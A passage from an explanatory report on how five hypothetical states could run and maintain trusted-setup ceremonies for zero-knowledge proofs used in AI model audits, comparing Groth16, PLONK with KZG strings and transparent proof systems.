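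2. **They choose a coordinator.** It might be a treaty body or a university in a third country. Every party receives a copy of each file, so a new coordinator can take over at any time.
3. **Each of the five contributes.** Each uses its own hardware and its own program, with different libraries for curve arithmetic and random numbers. They draw lots for the order. Nobody hands over a secret, a computer or source code.
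4. **The public contributes.** Anyone can join for three months. The five have already contributed by then, so a failure in this stage cannot make the string less safe for them. If it collapses, they can fall back on the string from the end of the third step.
5. **The parties apply a beacon, if they want one.** The security proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues doesn't require it.
6. **Everyone checks the transcript.** Each of the five runs its own checking program, looks for its own contribution and signs a hash of the final string. The string comes into force when all five signatures cover the same hash.

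For the beacon, the parties can extend Cankaya and colleagues' method for generating joint random numbers from two parties to five. Each party publishes a hash of a random number, and once all five hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers. In a toy version with four binary digits, the numbers are 9, 4, 12, 7 and 2. Each digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the inputs have a 1 in that position, so the result is 4. If the last party sees the other four numbers and refuses to reveal its 2, the result is 6 instead. It can choose between these two outcomes, but this does not help it learn τ.

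#### Agreeing on the circuits

Even with a sound string, the parties must agree on what the proof means. They have to agree on the circuit's source code, and each should compile it independently and compare the keys. They also have to agree on how much rounding is acceptable. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that current tools for neural networks can introduce a relative error of up to 0.1% and that the proof concerns the rounded model. An answer close to a threshold could therefore pass in the rounded model and fail in the original.

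Their framework makes a hash of the circuit, the rounded weights and the lookup tables part of every proof's public input. If the developer recompiles the circuit, the hash changes and earlier proofs do not count for the new version. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system in which writers prove that a person typed a text. It recommends a public register that lists each version of the circuit with its own ceremony transcript. Verifiers would accept several versions while users switch, and a second list would show which versions have known faults and when they expire. The paper also recommends building the verification key into the verifiers' software, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. The five parties could use the same arrangement.

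#### Newcomers and withdrawals

Suppose a third state, Vestland, joins two years later and trusts none of the earlier contributors. If the proofs use KZG, it can add its own secret to the string. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) states that the new string is trustworthy if either the old string was trustworthy or the person who updated it was honest. The original five can therefore switch to Vestland's version without trusting Vestland, if its contribution passes the usual checks.

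The developers then have to commit to their weights again. To show that the weights are unchanged, a developer commits to the same polynomial under both strings, hashes the two commitments to get a random point, and opens both there. For the polynomial 3X + 2 from the earlier example, both openings at 8 give 26. If the developer had changed the weights, the two values would almost always differ. The opening reveals one value of the polynomial, so the developer needs one more random number to keep the weights hidden.

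Vestland cannot rely on proofs made with the old string. If it wants certificates for models already on the market, the developers have to make new proofs. To limit this work, the treaty members could admit new states once a year and publish one new string for all of them.

The parties also need a rule for retiring strings. Hassan and Rouhani number their strings, and a new one takes effect only after its ceremony has finished and the network has recorded the result on a blockchain. The old string remains available until the network has finished with every proof that uses it. Audit certificates last for years, so the five parties should keep old strings for checking old certificates but accept no new proofs made with them.

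Groth16 makes it hard to add a party later. To avoid trusting others, a newcomer such as Vestland would have to contribute to phase 1, and the parties would then have to repeat phase 2 for every circuit in the register. If Vestland contributed only to phase 2, it would have to rely on someone else's honesty in phase 1.

Withdrawals cause less trouble. If Sudria leaves the agreement, its contribution stays in the string. Even if Sudria kept its secret and publishes it, a forger would still need the secrets of Alder, Birch, Cedar, Norland and every other contributor. The remaining members need a new string only if some of them, or outsiders who use the proofs, had relied on Sudria as the one honest contributor.

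A party may also leave halfway through the ceremony. The others can drop that party, as Hassan and Rouhani's system does, and continue from the last valid string, but each of the five should have the right to a second attempt. Otherwise, the coordinator could shut out a party by blaming a network fault.

### The yearly burden of phase 2

If the five parties use Groth16, they need a new phase 2 ceremony whenever a circuit changes. Condrey estimates that a contributor with an ordinary computer needs about eight minutes for a circuit of 77,000 constraints, so at least 50 people can contribute in a day. He expects to repeat the ceremony every 12 to 24 months, because the typing habits his circuit measures change slowly.

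Audits of AI models would change much faster. Suppose three developers each introduce four new architectures a year and need two circuits for each, one for safety tests and one for checking the training. That makes 24 circuits a year, and if corrections add six more, the parties would have to hold 30 phase 2 ceremonies.

The time per contribution grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's size. At Condrey's rate, a circuit of 10 million constraints takes each contributor about 17 hours. The five parties and 20 public contributors would need 18 days to contribute in turn. Thirty such ceremonies held one after another would take about a year and a half, so several would have to run at once.

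Staff time depends on how often people have to prepare a clean computer, watch over it and destroy it. The table assumes this takes two people two days each time.

| Arrangement | Phase 2 sittings per year | Computer time per party | Staff time per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16, one ceremony for each circuit | 30 | 22 days | 120 person-days |
| Groth16, circuits grouped every three months | 4 | 22 days | 16 person-days |
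| Groth16 only as a wrapper around another proof | 1 | 17 hours | 4 person-days |
| PLONK with a KZG string | 0 | None | None |

Grouping the circuits saves most of the staff time, but a developer with a new model may have to wait three months for its keys. Commercial pressure would then push the parties to hurry ceremonies and use few contributors. A wrapper needs a new ceremony only when the inner proof system or the program that checks the inner proofs changes.

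The first two arrangements are impractical for large models anyway. One run of the smallest GPT-2 on a 32-token prompt needs about 2.8 billion multiplications. If each multiplication were one constraint, a single contribution would take 202 days at Condrey's rate. Faster machines would shorten this, but few outsiders could afford to take part.

Condrey chose Groth16 for its short proofs and fast checking, and accepted a separate setup for each circuit because his circuit rarely changes. He recommends a universal setup for circuits that change often. For his circuit, he estimates that PLONK proofs would be about 500 bytes instead of 256 and take 25 milliseconds to check instead of 8.2. A verifier that checks 10,000 proofs a day would need less than three extra minutes of computing time, a far smaller burden for the five parties than 30 ceremonies.

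### A new string, an old string or no string

#### Reusing an existing string

An existing string is free and available immediately. Its contributors also could not have known that AI developers would rely on it. Linea proves transactions with strings from three older ceremonies and has never run its own. When its circuits change, it generates new keys and a new verifier contract from the same strings. It would need another string only for a longer circuit, a different curve or another commitment scheme.

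The five parties can also remove their doubts about an old string by contributing to it, which is why PSE keeps Perpetual Powers of Tau open. Once Alder, Birch, Cedar, Norland and Sudria have all contributed, a new string on the same curve would give them no further assurance. The old string also includes contributions from earlier participants, some of whom outsiders may trust.

The main obstacle is that Perpetual Powers of Tau uses BN254, and further contributions cannot strengthen a weak curve. When Scaramuzza and colleagues chose a KZG system on BN254 for a bank's risk model, they accepted the quantum risk because such audits matter for only five to ten years. The warnings of December 2026 make it hard to justify relying on BN254 for that long, even if attackers have no quantum computer.

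#### Making a new string

The parties can choose a stronger curve only if they make a new string. Making one also lets them set its length and decide from the start who keeps the records. A new ceremony may help politically too, since officials who took part can explain to their parliaments why they trust the string.

Official approval may be harder to get. *Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs applied to Electronic Attestation of Attributes* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, notes that SOG-IS, a European group that approves cryptography for government use, has not approved BLS12-381. It also cites a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that NIST was unlikely to standardise a signature scheme based on this curve because a quantum computer could break it. A larger pairing curve would face the same objection. A state that allows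 only approved cryptography in its official decisions might be unable to accept any KZG proof, even if the ceremony went well.

#### Using a transparent system

With a transparent proof system, which needs no trusted setup, the parties don't have to choose contributors and a coordinator or set rules for newcomers. Vestland could check every old certificate on the day it joined. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of payment systems that central banks might use for digital money, favors the system without a trusted setup whenever two are otherwise equivalent.

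European Union member states have already avoided a dispute over who should run a ceremony, without having to discuss the question. *ANNEX B*, part of the specification for the EU's age verification app, compares five schemes with which people can prove that they are old enough without revealing their date of birth. It calls one by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, which needs no trusted setup, the most promising. The annex cites the scheme's compatibility with existing credentials as the reason, and its four requirements do not mention the setup.

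Transparent proofs are longer, but this matters little to a government because thousands of them fit on a laptop. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records detects misreporting with 96% confidence if 0.1% of all records are misreported. If each check required a hash-based proof of 300 kibibytes, the proofs would total about one gigabyte, compared with 410 kilobytes for Groth16.

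The main difficulty is proving time, since no public hash-based prover can yet handle a large language model from end to end. Until one can, the parties could use Hyrax on an ordinary elliptic curve, which needs no ceremony, though a quantum computer would break it. If they also need a short proof, they can wrap the transparent proof in a shorter one that uses a KZG string. They can keep the longer proof on file so that a party that distrusts the string can check it instead.

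The parties would still have to agree on a hash function. Sudria may insist on its own national standard, similar to China's SM3. The developer can build every Merkle tree with both functions, so that changing the data later would require breaking both. This takes much more computation if the developer also wants to shorten the proof, because the wrapper then has to recompute the hashes. Condrey estimates that one SHA-256 hash takes about 25,000 constraints inside a circuit, compared with 250 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for SNARKs. Cryptographers have studied Poseidon for less time than SHA-256, so each state would have to decide whether it trusts Poseidon enough to accept the shorter proof.
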